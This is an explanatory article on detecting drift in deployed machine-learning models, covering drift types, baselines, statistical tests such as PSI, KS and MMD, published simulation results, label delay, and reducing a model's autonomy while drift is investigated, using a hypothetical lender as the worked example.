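# Detecting and responding to model drift in deployed machine-learning systems, including automatic reduction of autonomy

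## What model drift is and what can be observed of it

Model drift is a change, after a machine-learning model is deployed, in the data it receives, the decisions it makes or the quality of those decisions. The model learns a rule from past examples, such as loan applications with a record of who repaid, or X-rays with a radiologist's diagnosis. Its developers usually freeze the rule and apply it to new cases, assuming that these resemble the old ones. That assumption can fail because applicants, diseases, prices and record-keeping habits keep changing.

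The people who run a model detect drift by comparing a window, meaning a batch of recent cases, with a baseline, meaning data or measured behaviour from a period when the model worked acceptably. Some writers use "drift" for only one particular kind of change, and others only for lost accuracy. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe the field's common terminology as nascent. The broad sense, any change from the baseline, is useful because it leaves open whether the change matters. Harmful drift is drift that pushes error, unfairness or another stated loss above a tolerated level.

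### Which part of the distribution changes

Write X for a model's inputs and Y for the correct answer. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of meeting each combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of an answer Y given an input X. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students have learned, classifies drift by which factor changes.

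In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a hospital's patients grow older on average, but a given scan still means what it did before (*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*). In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, flu becomes more common in winter but looks the same in the patients who have it (Dolin, Li and colleagues, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025). In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, a patchy shadow on a chest X-ray that once counted as bacterial pneumonia might count as Covid-19 after 2020 (*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, 2024).

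These categories overlap because they come from two ways of factoring the same joint distribution. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 10% of other patients. If the share of patients with flu rises from 2% to 10%, the share with a fever rises from 11% to 17%, and the probability that a feverish patient has flu rises from about 14% to 47%, even though flu causes fever as often as before. Dolin and colleagues define concept drift strictly, with P(X) held fixed. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, don't require this. Their definition is probably more useful to anyone running a model, since real changes seldom affect only one factor.

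Faulty data can look like any of these kinds of drift. If a payroll feed starts to deliver monthly income in a field that used to hold annual income, the observed P(X) changes abruptly, but the relation the model should learn stays the same. Sadeghian and colleagues treat this as a separate case because retraining, the usual remedy, would teach the model the errors in the data.

Drift also differs in pace. *CaDrift* (2026), which describes a generator of artificial data streams, calls a change abrupt when it happens in a single time step and gradual when the old and new patterns coexist before the new one takes over. Incremental drift adds a slight change at every step. Recurrent drift brings back an old pattern, as seasons do. For example, a shop that compares each December with the preceding November will detect drift every year.

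### A lender as worked example

A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide 1,000 loan applications a day without a person's approval. The model approves 600 of them (60%), made up of 496 of the 800 applicants in group A (62%) and 104 of the 200 in group B (52%). Of each day's 600 approved loans, 30 default (5%), and the lender learns of these defaults after 90 days. It tolerates a default rate of up to 7%, or 42 of each day's loans. Its staff can decide 400 cases a day by hand.

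Suppose an advertising campaign brings in younger applicants with short credit histories. The inputs shift at once and the approval rate may fall, but if the model already weighs short histories correctly, defaults stay at 5% and the drift does the lender no harm. Suppose instead that borrowing costs rise while the same sort of people apply, with the same incomes and debts. The model gives them the same scores and approves the same 600, but 8% of those borrowers default. Losses pass the tolerated level even though every input looks normal.

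*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) creates a pure case of the second situation for an experiment by swapping labels and leaving every input unchanged. Because the inputs are the same before and after the swap, no method that looks only at inputs can detect the change, however much data it uses.

Drift can also make a model worse on one measure but not on another, so monitoring a single measure can miss the harm. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model built on 2016 and 2017 data on six later years without retraining it. The model's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random patient who needed admission above a random one who did not) rose from 0.860 in training to an average of 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

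### What a monitor can observe, and when

Sadeghian and colleagues track two kinds of measurement. They can compute some immediately from inputs alone, but those that need correct answers must wait for the label delay, the time between a decision and the outcome that shows whether it was right. For the lender, this delay is 90 days.

| Signal | When the lender has it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
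|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including missing fields and late feeds | When the application arrives | Covariate shift, broken data | Concept drift with stable inputs |
| Scores, the model's estimates of default risk | Moments later | A change in the mix of applicants as the model ranks them | Whether the scores are still right |
| Decisions | The same day | An approval rate that leaves 60% | Whether the approvals were sound |
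| Outcomes | 90 days after approval | A default rate that approaches or passes 7% | The 400 applicants a day whom the model declines |
| Group differences | Approvals the same day, defaults after 90 days | A gap wider than 62% against 52% | Small changes in group B, with about five defaults a day at the average rate |

The behaviour of people who work alongside a model can also signal drift. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides and excessive alerts among the practical warning signs.

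The early signals do seem to be informative. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation and found that missing inputs and late data gave early indication of trouble, while outcomes arrived too late to do so. This is field evidence, but the sample is small, and an association between missing fields and later decline does not show that one causes the other. Indirect monitoring may still miss the drift that matters clinically, a limitation listed in the table's first row and noted in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*.

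### When a number becomes an alarm

Default counts vary even when nothing has changed. The lender expects 30 defaults from one day's 600 loans, but chance alone can produce 25 from one day and 36 from another. A hypothesis test is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding when a count is too far from the expected number to attribute to chance. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that the default rate is still 5%. The lender then chooses a significance level, which is the highest probability of an alarm it will accept when the null hypothesis is true, often 5%.

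If each of 600 loans has an independent 5% risk of default, the chance of 40 or more defaults is about 4%, and the chance of 39 or more is about 6%. A test at the 5% significance level therefore raises an alarm at 40 or more defaults. With one test a day, the lender should expect about 15 false alarms a year even if the default rate stays at 5%.

Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when drift of a given size is present. If the true rate rises to 7%, a day's lending yields 42 defaults on average. The count reaches the alarm threshold of 40 only about 65% of the time, so the test misses the drift on roughly one day in three. Pooling a week's 4,200 loans raises power above 99%, because at the same significance level the threshold is 234 defaults and a 7% rate produces about 294. Pooling also increases detection delay, the time from the start of drift to the alarm, because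 the lender must wait for the week's loans to accumulate. These calculations somewhat overstate the test's performance because they treat loans as independent risks. Loans tend to go bad together when an employer closes or a recession starts, so real counts vary more.

What an alarm means also depends on which null hypothesis the lender tests. Dolin and colleagues distinguish two: that the data distribution is the same before and after deployment, and that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which the user chooses. For the lender, τ is two percentage points of default. At a true default rate of 6%, the distribution has changed but the loss of performance is within tolerance, so an alarm would be correct under the first test and false under the second. The second test also requires stronger evidence, and on one day's loans it raises an alarm only if there are more than 50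 defaults. Dolin and colleagues write that one accepts the null hypothesis when a test raises no alarm. This overstates the result, since with 65% power a day without an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### How common degradation is

The headline of the Towards Data Science article *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* presents a commonly cited figure as a fact about machine-learning models in general. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022, *Scientific Reports*), but the study's measurement was much more specific.

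Vela and colleagues paired four standard methods for predicting a numerical quantity (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network) with 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments on historical records. In each simulation, they trained the model on the year before a random date, waited a random number of days without retraining it, and then divided its error on new data by its error at the start. A ratio of 1 means no ageing, and 2 means that the error has doubled. They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs.

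None of those models was being used to make decisions, and none was retrained, as many operators' models are. Of the 32 datasets, 15 cover flight delays at American airports and 11 cover share prices, so they are not a representative sample of what organisations deploy. The paper gives no cut-off for counting a pair as degraded, so readers cannot tell how many of the 91% got slightly worse and how many became useless. The figure could also be biased downwards, because Vela and colleagues kept only datasets without abrupt changes, which deployed models can encounter. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Time for Pathology AI* that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade, and that degradation is a risk rather than a certainty.

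The more durable finding is that models differ in how long they stay accurate. On the same dataset, the neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while ridge regression stayed accurate throughout. Other models in the study kept their accuracy for years even though their data drifted.

Later studies of historical data are just as mixed. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* found strong evidence of decline in every model it tested. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes hospital mortality models that, when tested on 1.83 million Maryland discharge records, remained effective for over a year and then declined gradually. By contrast, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on Hong Kong patients from 2018 and found an AUROC of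 0.852 with ten-year-old training data and 0.878 with one-year-old data. Outside medicine, *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found no general slow decline in forecasts of computer load on 16 time series. Error jumped suddenly in some series, and in at least one it later fell back.

Evidence from live systems is scarcer. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) examines two models running in the patient-record system of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicts readmission and performed steadily for about four years, with a possible trend in the last year. The other predicts suicidal behaviour, and staff track how many patients they must screen to find one true case. That number had a monthly median of 19 in the first year but rose to 136 in February 2021 because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a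 much broader population. Among the original kind of patient, it was still 22. The rise to 136 was the worst deterioration in the study, and a monitor that checked only the model's code would have missed it.

None of Kopanitsa's four systems maintained the performance it had shown in validation. Their calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, often worsened before their ability to rank patients did. Kopanitsa excluded systems whose operators retrained them or adjusted their thresholds, so the result applies only to models left unchanged. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a statistically significant but modest decline in the performance of a model that predicts deaths after surgery. These studies are reason enough to plan for degradation, but they can't be used to estimate its rate across deployed systems, because none of them sampled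 such systems broadly and none followed a lender.

### From alarm to restored autonomy

An alarm is only useful if somebody has decided what to do when it goes off. At the workshops that informed the report by Rao and colleagues, one participant complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The basic plan is a loop with four stages: detecting the drift, restricting the system, investigating the cause, and restoring the system's autonomy.

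Most support for the later stages comes from proposals. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends that hospitals review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw a degraded system according to the risk. Yousef and colleagues propose separate thresholds for a warning and for a stop, and revalidating a suspended tool before anyone switches it back on. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a related loop in simulation on 13 data streams, with rules for when to retrain, alert a person or return to an earlier version. Contrary to their prediction, the loop did not beat simpler policies in every comparison.

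The lender restricts the model by temporarily lowering its autonomy level, which is how much it may do without a person's approval. A fallback must then decide in the model's place, whether a person, an earlier version or a simple rule. Staff can handle 400 of the day's 1,000 applications, so the other 600 must wait, go to another fallback or stay with the suspect model. Meanwhile, investigators work out whether they are seeing harmful drift, harmless drift, a broken data feed or chance variation. The lender restores the model's autonomy once the model has been repaired or cleared and performs acceptably on current cases. The model may also need a new baseline, because the old one may describe a population of borrowers that no longer applies for loans.

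## Comparing inputs and decisions with a baseline

The lender can detect drift fastest by comparing the model's inputs, scores and decisions with a baseline, because it has this data long before it learns of any defaults. The comparison can establish that the applicants or the model's treatment of them has changed, but not that the model has become less accurate.

### Choosing the baseline

A model's training data are the easiest baseline to obtain, and Microsoft describes them as the usual choice in its older tool for monitoring datasets. But a model fits its training data more closely than it fits new data, so its scores on ordinary live data can look like drift by comparison. NannyML, which sells monitoring software, tested this in a small experiment. Its blog post, *There's Data Drift, But Does It Matter?*, reports more alarms when the baseline was training data than when it was test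 data, which the model had not been trained on.

Training data may also describe the wrong population. The lender knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so its training set leaves out everyone it declined. Live applicants include people like those it declined, so the live data would differ from the training set on the first day even if nothing had changed. Validation data, the cases that developers set aside to check the model, avoid the problem of close fit, but they usually come from the same records and so leave out the same people.

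Data from the first weeks of live use comes from the right population and through the right data feeds. *Monitor, detect, and handle model performance degradation*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, tells developers to set baselines during training and validation. Another AWS page, *Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, recommends early production data from a representative period, because a live system may not perform as it did in release tests. But if a model performs badly from the start, a baseline built from live data will treat that performance as normal. The lender could use its first month, 30,000 applications, as a provisional baseline and confirm it once the loan outcomes are known and the default rate is near 5%.

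A single day of data would be too small a baseline. An approval rate measured on 1,000 cases is typically off, by chance, by about 1.5 percentage points, and that error would affect every later comparison.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline stays the same until somebody replaces it, while a rolling baseline moves forward in time, so each week's cases are compared with those of the week before. *One or Two Things We Know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) also describes windows that keep their starting point and grow as new cases arrive. Microsoft now uses recent production data as the baseline unless the user changes it, whereas the monitoring company Fiddler recommends a fixed pre-deployment baseline for most uses.

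A rolling baseline can hide slow drift because it moves with the data. Suppose the lender's approval rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point every week. Chance alone makes two weekly rates, each from 7,000 applications, differ by about 0.8 points (one standard error). A test at the 5% significance level that compares neighbouring weeks would therefore raise an alarm in about 6% of weeks, compared with 5% if nothing were changing. After 20 weeks, the rate would have dropped from 60% to 55% with almost no increase in alarms. With the first week as a fixed baseline, the gap would pass two standard errors in about the seventh week and reach six by the twentieth.

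Splunk's *Monitor KPI data drift in ITSI*, documentation for a system that monitors computer infrastructure, describes a case in which disk use rises over several weeks. Thresholds that adapt daily rise with it, so nobody gets a warning until the disk fills and data may be lost. Leaving a gap between the baseline and the window helps somewhat. If the lender compared each week with the one four weeks earlier, the same drift would raise an alarm in about 23% of weeks.

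A fixed baseline has the opposite problem, because it raises alarms over ordinary seasonal changes. If many people with weak credit apply every December, a baseline from June will trigger an alarm every December. A lasting trend is worse. O'Reilly's *Dealing with Trends and Seasonality* points out that a series that keeps rising must eventually cross any fixed upper limit, even if the rise is harmless.

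The usual way to account for seasonality is to compare each period with the same point in an earlier cycle. *Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for a small data-quality tool called Baselinr, offers a baseline from the same day a week earlier, which accounts for weekly cycles. Accounting for yearly cycles requires data from the previous December, which a new model won't have until it has run for a year, and that December may itself have been unusual. The lender would probably do best to use both a fixed baseline and the previous December. If this December differs from the fixed baseline but matches the previous December, seasonality is a plausible explanation. If it differs from both, someone should investigate.

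### Choosing the window

*A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) warns that small windows risk false alarms and large ones risk missed drift. The warning about small windows applies to measures with a fixed limit, such as the population stability index below, but not to hypothesis tests. A test at the 5% level has about the same false-alarm rate at any window size, because its threshold widens as the sample shrinks.

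Large windows miss brief drift. A one-day fall from 60% to 55% is 3.2 standard errors from the baseline that day, but only 1.2 when the lender pools it with six normal days. Large windows are better at detecting a small, lasting fall. A drop to 58.5% is one standard error from the baseline on a single day and 2.6 over a week. Since nobody knows in advance which kind of drift will occur, the lender has reason to run daily and weekly windows side by side, although the extra tests will produce more false alarms.

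The table lists the main ways of comparing a window with a baseline. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed.

| Comparison | What goes in | What comes out | Sample it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion test | One yes-or-no rate | Distance from the baseline in standard errors, and a p-value | About 760 cases to catch a fall from 60% to 55% four times in five |
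| Chi-square test | Counts in several categories | One total, and a p-value | By custom, at least five expected cases in each category |
| Population stability index (PSI) | Shares of cases in categories or bins | A size of change, from 0 upwards | Several hundred cases with ten bins |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | The same shares | A size of change between 0 and 0.69 | Much as for PSI |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test | One numerical column | The largest gap between two cumulative curves, and a p-value | About 740 cases before a gap of 0.05 passes the 5% threshold |
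| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Many columns together | A difference in average similarity, and a p-value | Hundreds or thousands of cases, with a cost that grows as their square |
| Classifier test | Many columns together | Accuracy at telling old cases from new, and a p-value | Well over 100 cases, half of them for training |

### Testing rates and categories

Take a baseline rate p₀ and a rate p in a window of n cases. The proportion test computes

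z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The denominator is the standard error, which is how much chance typically moves a rate measured on n cases. Suppose the lender's approval rate falls from 60% to 55% on a day with 1,000 applications. The standard error is 1.55 percentage points, so z is about −3.2. Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about once in 800 days.

This formula treats the baseline rate as exact. If the baseline is a sample of m cases, 1/n becomes 1/n + 1/m. With a month of baseline data, z hardly changes, but with a single day it moves closer to zero, to about −2.3.

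Like the earlier calculations for defaults, the formula assumes that cases are independent. If different kinds of people apply on Mondays than on Sundays, the formula understates how much daily rates vary. The lender can check this by calculating the standard deviation of its past daily rates. If it is 2.5 percentage points instead of 1.55, the fall to 55% is only two standard deviations, which is much less unusual.

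The chi-square test extends the idea to several categories. With an observed count O and an expected count E in each category, it computes

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The lender approved 550 applications against an expected 600 and refused 450 against an expected 400, which gives a chi-square total of 10.4. This is the square of the proportion test's result, 3.2, because the two tests are equivalent when there are only two categories.

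Using more categories lets the test detect changes that don't appear in an overall rate. Suppose approvals in group A rise from 496 to 520 while those in group B fall from 104 to 80. The lender still approves 600 applications and still receives 200 from group B, so testing either figure alone shows no change. Across the four combinations of group and decision, however, χ² is 14.6, well above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the lender must think beforehand to combine those two columns. Twenty columns make 190 pairs, and many of the resulting categories would hold too few cases to test.

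### Measuring the size of a change

The population stability index is a standard tool in credit scoring. With q for a category's share of the baseline and p for its share of the window,

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, describes PSI as the symmetrised form of Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. To apply PSI to a numeric variable such as income, analysts first divide its values into bins, often ten that each hold an equal share of the baseline data. They customarily treat a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change and a PSI above 0.2 or 0.25, depending on the author, as a substantial change.

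On the day the approval rate fell from 60% to 55%, approvals contribute (0.55 − 0.60) ln(0.55/0.60) = 0.0044 to the PSI and refusals contribute 0.0059. The PSI is therefore about 0.01, a tenth of the lowest commonly used limit, although the proportion test put the fall at 3.2 standard errors.

The two disagree because PSI leaves out the number of cases. For small changes, ln(p/q) is close to (p − q)/q, so PSI is close to Σ (p − q)²/q, and χ² is that sum multiplied by n. For the lender, 1,000 × 0.0102 gives 10.2, almost exactly the chi-square value. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) gives the general result that, if nothing has changed, PSI approximately follows 1/n + 1/m times a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of categories.

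PSI would therefore be 0.01 whether the approval rate fell to 55% among 100 applicants or among 100,000. With 100 applicants, that fall is one standard error and could easily be chance; with 100,000, it is 32 standard errors. On the lender's 1,000 daily cases, the approval rate would have to drop to about 44% before PSI reached 0.1, whereas a chi-square test at the 5% level corresponds to a PSI limit of only 0.004.

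The proportion test checks whether chance could explain the difference, and PSI measures how large the difference is. On a year's 365,000 applications, a fall in the approval rate from 60% to 59.8% is about 2.5 standard errors but too small to matter. A fall of five points means 50 more refusals every day, yet a monitor that used only the 0.1 PSI limit would not flag it. The lender should test for chance first and then judge the size of the change by the number of extra applicants refused.

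*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports the same complaint from credit-risk researchers, that the usual interpretation of PSI ignores both the sample size and the number of categories. In small samples, this causes false alarms rather than missed drift. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for PSI and presents it as the first rigorous account of PSI's uncertainty. That claim is too strong, because the 2023 review already describes the chi-square result.

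PSI is also fragile where categories are rare. One that grows from 0.1% of the baseline to 3% of the window adds 0.099 by itself, and one that was empty in the baseline makes the index infinite. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. A previously empty category that now holds 3% of cases adds only about 0.01. The 2025 paper treats lower sensitivity as a drawback of this maximum, but for small changes the divergence is about an eighth of PSI (0.0013 on the lender's day), so an alert threshold an eighth as high would work equally well. The two measures differ mainly for large changes and rare categories. Neither accounts for sample size or detects movement of cases within a bin.

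### Comparing distributions of scores

Binning discards information, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does without it. For every value x, it takes the share of baseline cases at or below x and the corresponding share of the window. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_window(x) − F_baseline(x)|

With n cases in the window and m in the baseline, the threshold at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). The lender approves applicants whose estimated default risk is at or below a cut-off. If approvals fall from 60% to 55%, the two cumulative distributions differ by 0.05 at the cut-off, so D, the largest gap between them, is at least 0.05. The threshold is 0.044 with a month of baseline data, so the test raises an alarm. It rises to 0.061 with a single day of baseline data, and the test then raises an alarm only if the gap exceeds 0.061 at some other score.

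The KS test detects changes better in the middle of a distribution than at its ends. If the share of extremely risky applicants doubles from 1% to 2%, the test statistic D may be no more than 0.01, which is far too small to trigger an alarm. In a proportion test on that share alone, the change would be roughly three standard errors. A lender that cares most about its riskiest applicants should therefore test their share separately.

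### Comparing many columns at once

Testing each column separately increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent columns and a 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of columns, so each column is tested at 0.25%. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to an open-source library of detectors, notes that if the columns are related, as income and loan size are, the correction makes false alarms much rarer than intended. The tests are then also less likely to detect real drift. Because each test examines only one column, none can detect a change in the relationship between columns.

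Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole cases. It starts from a kernel, a formula that scores the similarity of two cases a and b from 1 (identical) down towards 0:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the cases over all columns, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The statistic is then

MMD² = average k(new, new) + average k(old, old) − 2 × average k(new, old)

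If nothing has changed, a new case is on average as similar to old cases as to other new ones, and the terms cancel except for random variation. To find the p-value, the program shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the cases several hundred times and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. Comparing 1,000 new cases with 1,000 old ones takes about two million similarity scores. The result depends on σ and on the columns' units. A column with very large numbers can dominate every distance and hide drift in the others.

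A classifier can also do the comparison. The lender labels 1,000 baseline applications "old" and one day's 1,000 "new", trains a small model on half of them and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the model should get about 500 of its 1,000 test cases right, so 527 or more would be significant at the 5% level. Investigators can then start with the cases the model most confidently labels "new". But training uses half the data, which leaves only the other half for the test. If the only difference were the fall in approvals to 55%, even the best possible classifier would be right just 52.5% of the time, and the test would miss the change slightly more often than not.

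If part of a detector learns from data, that part needs training cases separate from the baseline. Otherwise, as Seldon explains, it overfits the baseline and becomes too sensitive to every new window.

### How well the methods detect simulated drift

The formulas are backed by mathematical proofs, but the evidence on which method works best comes from simulations. Researchers add drift of a known size to a dataset and count the alarms.

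The best-known experiment is in *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which took two collections of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), and altered the test images in ten ways. Some changes added noise or rotated the images, some removed part of a class, and some did both. The experiment also varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or all) and the number of images available, from 10 to 10,000. The table gives the share of shifts that the main methods detected at the 5% significance level.

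| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained neural network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Chi-square test on the model's predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier test | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method was also the simplest to set up, because it uses the class probabilities that every classifier already produces. It did much better than a test on the predicted classes, which suggests that the lender should monitor its scores as well as its approvals. Detection rates varied widely between shifts, however, which the averages don't show. The best method detected weak noise in only 10% of trials, even with 10,000 images, but it detected a window containing only altered zeros in every trial with 20 images.

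The tests also raised an alarm on the unaltered MNIST data, because the handwritten sixes in its training and test sets differ slightly. This difference is real but harmless. To separate harmful from harmless changes, Rabanser and colleagues took the images that the classifier test had most confidently marked as new, obtained correct labels for them and checked the original model's accuracy on those images. This worked in their experiments and needed few labels. The lender would still have to wait 90 days for labels, and would never get them for declined applicants.

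More recent comparisons give conflicting results for MMD. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) gradually raised people's ages by 5 to 20 years in American census records with 14 columns. KS tests raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift and a classifier on up to 46%, but MMD almost never did. By contrast, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that KS and MMD both detected artificial drift in all 50 trials, with false alarms close to the chosen rate of 1%.

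The results probably differ because all ten columns shifted in the second study, whereas Singh shifted only one of 14. Singh attributes the result to the default kernel settings. The units may also have contributed, because the census data include a column of sampling weights that reach hundreds of thousands, and the paper doesn't list rescaling among its preparation steps. If the weights dominated the distances, a 20-year difference in age would barely have affected them.

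The largest test to date comes from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the *Failing Loudly* results to within an average of three to five percentage points. They then took 137.5 million rows from a table that feeds the retailer's recommendation system, added an artificial yes-or-no label, and changed the rule for assigning the label partway through. They divided the stream into 50 stretches and compared each with a fixed baseline. For MMD they used random Fourier features, an approximation that turns each row into 200 numbers and compares their averages. With this method, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of rows rather than to its square.

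When the drift changed between 5% and 10% of all labels, the approximate MMD raised an alarm in 80.4% of the stretches with drift and 3.2% of those without. Both figures are rough because Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario once and set the alarm threshold partly on the stretches they used to count false alarms. When the drift changed fewer than 0.6% of labels, the method detected nothing.

A simpler test might have done better there. The design implies that even the weak drift, when abrupt, raised the share of "yes" labels by about half a percentage point. With 100,000 baseline rows and 2.75 million in each stretch, that increase is roughly four standard errors on a proportion test, provided the share was otherwise steady. If an operator knows which quantity matters, testing it directly is usually more powerful than using a general method to look for any change.

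KS tests on each column were useless on the Trendyol data because they raised an alarm in every stretch, with or without drift. Two of the columns held identifiers, one with about 5.9 million different values, and the baseline and stream samples contained different ranges of these identifiers. The lender would make the same mistake by testing application numbers, which rise every day. Exact MMD, run on samples of 3,000 rows, gave false alarms in 98% of drift-free stretches, even though the same code had reproduced the published benchmark. One stretch also stood out in every test, which Pullu and colleagues attribute to daytime traffic patterns rather than the inserted drift.

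The study also ran tests on 20 artificial streams with concept drift but stable inputs. Every test that combined several columns through a kernel or a projection detected the drift, whereas tests of single input columns missed it in four of the five families of streams. But the combined columns included the correct label, so the result doesn't show that these tests can detect such drift from inputs alone. Pullu and colleagues suggest adding the model's predictions when no outcomes are available. That wouldn't help detect drift in streams like these if the model is frozen, because the distribution of its predictions changes only if the distribution of its inputs does.

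### Testing the model's confidence

Class probabilities worked well in *Failing Loudly*, which is consistent with an approach that ignores the inputs and monitors only the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top prediction. The same approach can be used for images, text or loan applications because it needs only one number per case. An early and careful example is *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, by Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), who trained a simple model on nine of the ten handwritten digits and then mixed the missing digit into its input. In each run the detector received 2,000 confidence values and no labels, and the unfamiliar digit could appear only after the first 1,000.

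Their detector found the point in the series where the values before and after differed most, and raised its threshold as the series grew to allow for repeated testing. One version used the Cramér-von Mises test, which resembles KS but adds up the gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest. Its false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%, and it seldom failed to detect the new digit. Detection was fastest when the new digit replaced all the others at once and slowest when it appeared gradually.

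The model was often more confident about the unfamiliar digit than about those it knew, so a monitor that checks only for falling confidence would miss some drift. Testing for any change in the distribution is safer. The detector also picked out up to ten suspicious images for a person to inspect, and in many scenarios at least 60% of them showed the new digit.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applies the same idea to models that screen text for harmful content. A KS test compares the latest scores with a fixed baseline. Fixing the baseline prevents it from adapting to drift but requires a calibration period at the start. Leong adds an MMD test on embeddings, the lists of numbers the classifier uses to represent each text internally, because embeddings can change while the distribution of scores stays the same.

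Tests of confidence, like tests of inputs and decisions, would not detect the rise in the lender's defaults when borrowing costs go up but applications look the same as before.

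## Detecting lost accuracy when outcomes arrive late or never

If defaults rise while applications still look normal, the lender can detect the change only from outcomes, which arrive late. With a label delay of 90 days, it will approve another 54,000 loans before it learns which of today's loans defaulted. If the default rate has just risen from 5% to 8%, about 1,620 more of those 54,000 loans will default than the lender expects. An early proxy such as a missed first payment could shorten the wait, but the lender would have to keep checking that missed first payments still predict default.

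Other outcomes never arrive, because the lender can't learn whether the 400 applicants it declines each day would have repaid. The model's own decisions determine which cases get an outcome, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. On a normal day, the lender makes 1,000 decisions and approves 570 borrowers who go on to repay. Between 57% and 97% of the day's decisions are therefore right, depending on how many of the declined applicants would have defaulted, and waiting longer doesn't narrow that range.

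The default rate can therefore hide a loss of accuracy or suggest a gain that didn't happen. If the model begins to reject reliable applicants with unusual jobs, the lender loses good customers while its default rate stays at 5%. If the lender tightens its cut-off, the default rate falls even though the model ranks applicants no better. Comparing borrowers with similar scores corrects for a new cut-off, but the repayment records don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

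### The limit on estimating accuracy without outcomes

The rise in borrowing costs shows the limit of estimates based only on applications. The same 1,000 applications could come from an economy in which 5% of approved borrowers default or from one in which 8% do. Such an estimate would be the same in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be worked out only with an assumption that fixes P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given an input. This holds even if the old data and the distribution of the new inputs are known perfectly. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) contains a similar proof for models that output a set of possible answers meant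 to include the right one at a chosen rate.

Assumptions that make estimation possible include covariate shift, provided that the new inputs fall within the range of the old ones, and label shift. The two can give very different estimates from the same data. Suppose 120 of the lender's 600 daily borrowers have short credit histories and 18 of them default, compared with 12 of the other 480. The number with short histories then rises to 132, while the total stays at 600. Covariate shift assumes that the default rate in each group is unchanged, which gives an estimate of 31.5 defaults a day. Label shift assumes that the share of borrowers with short histories is unchanged among those who default and among those who repay, which gives an estimate of 58.5.

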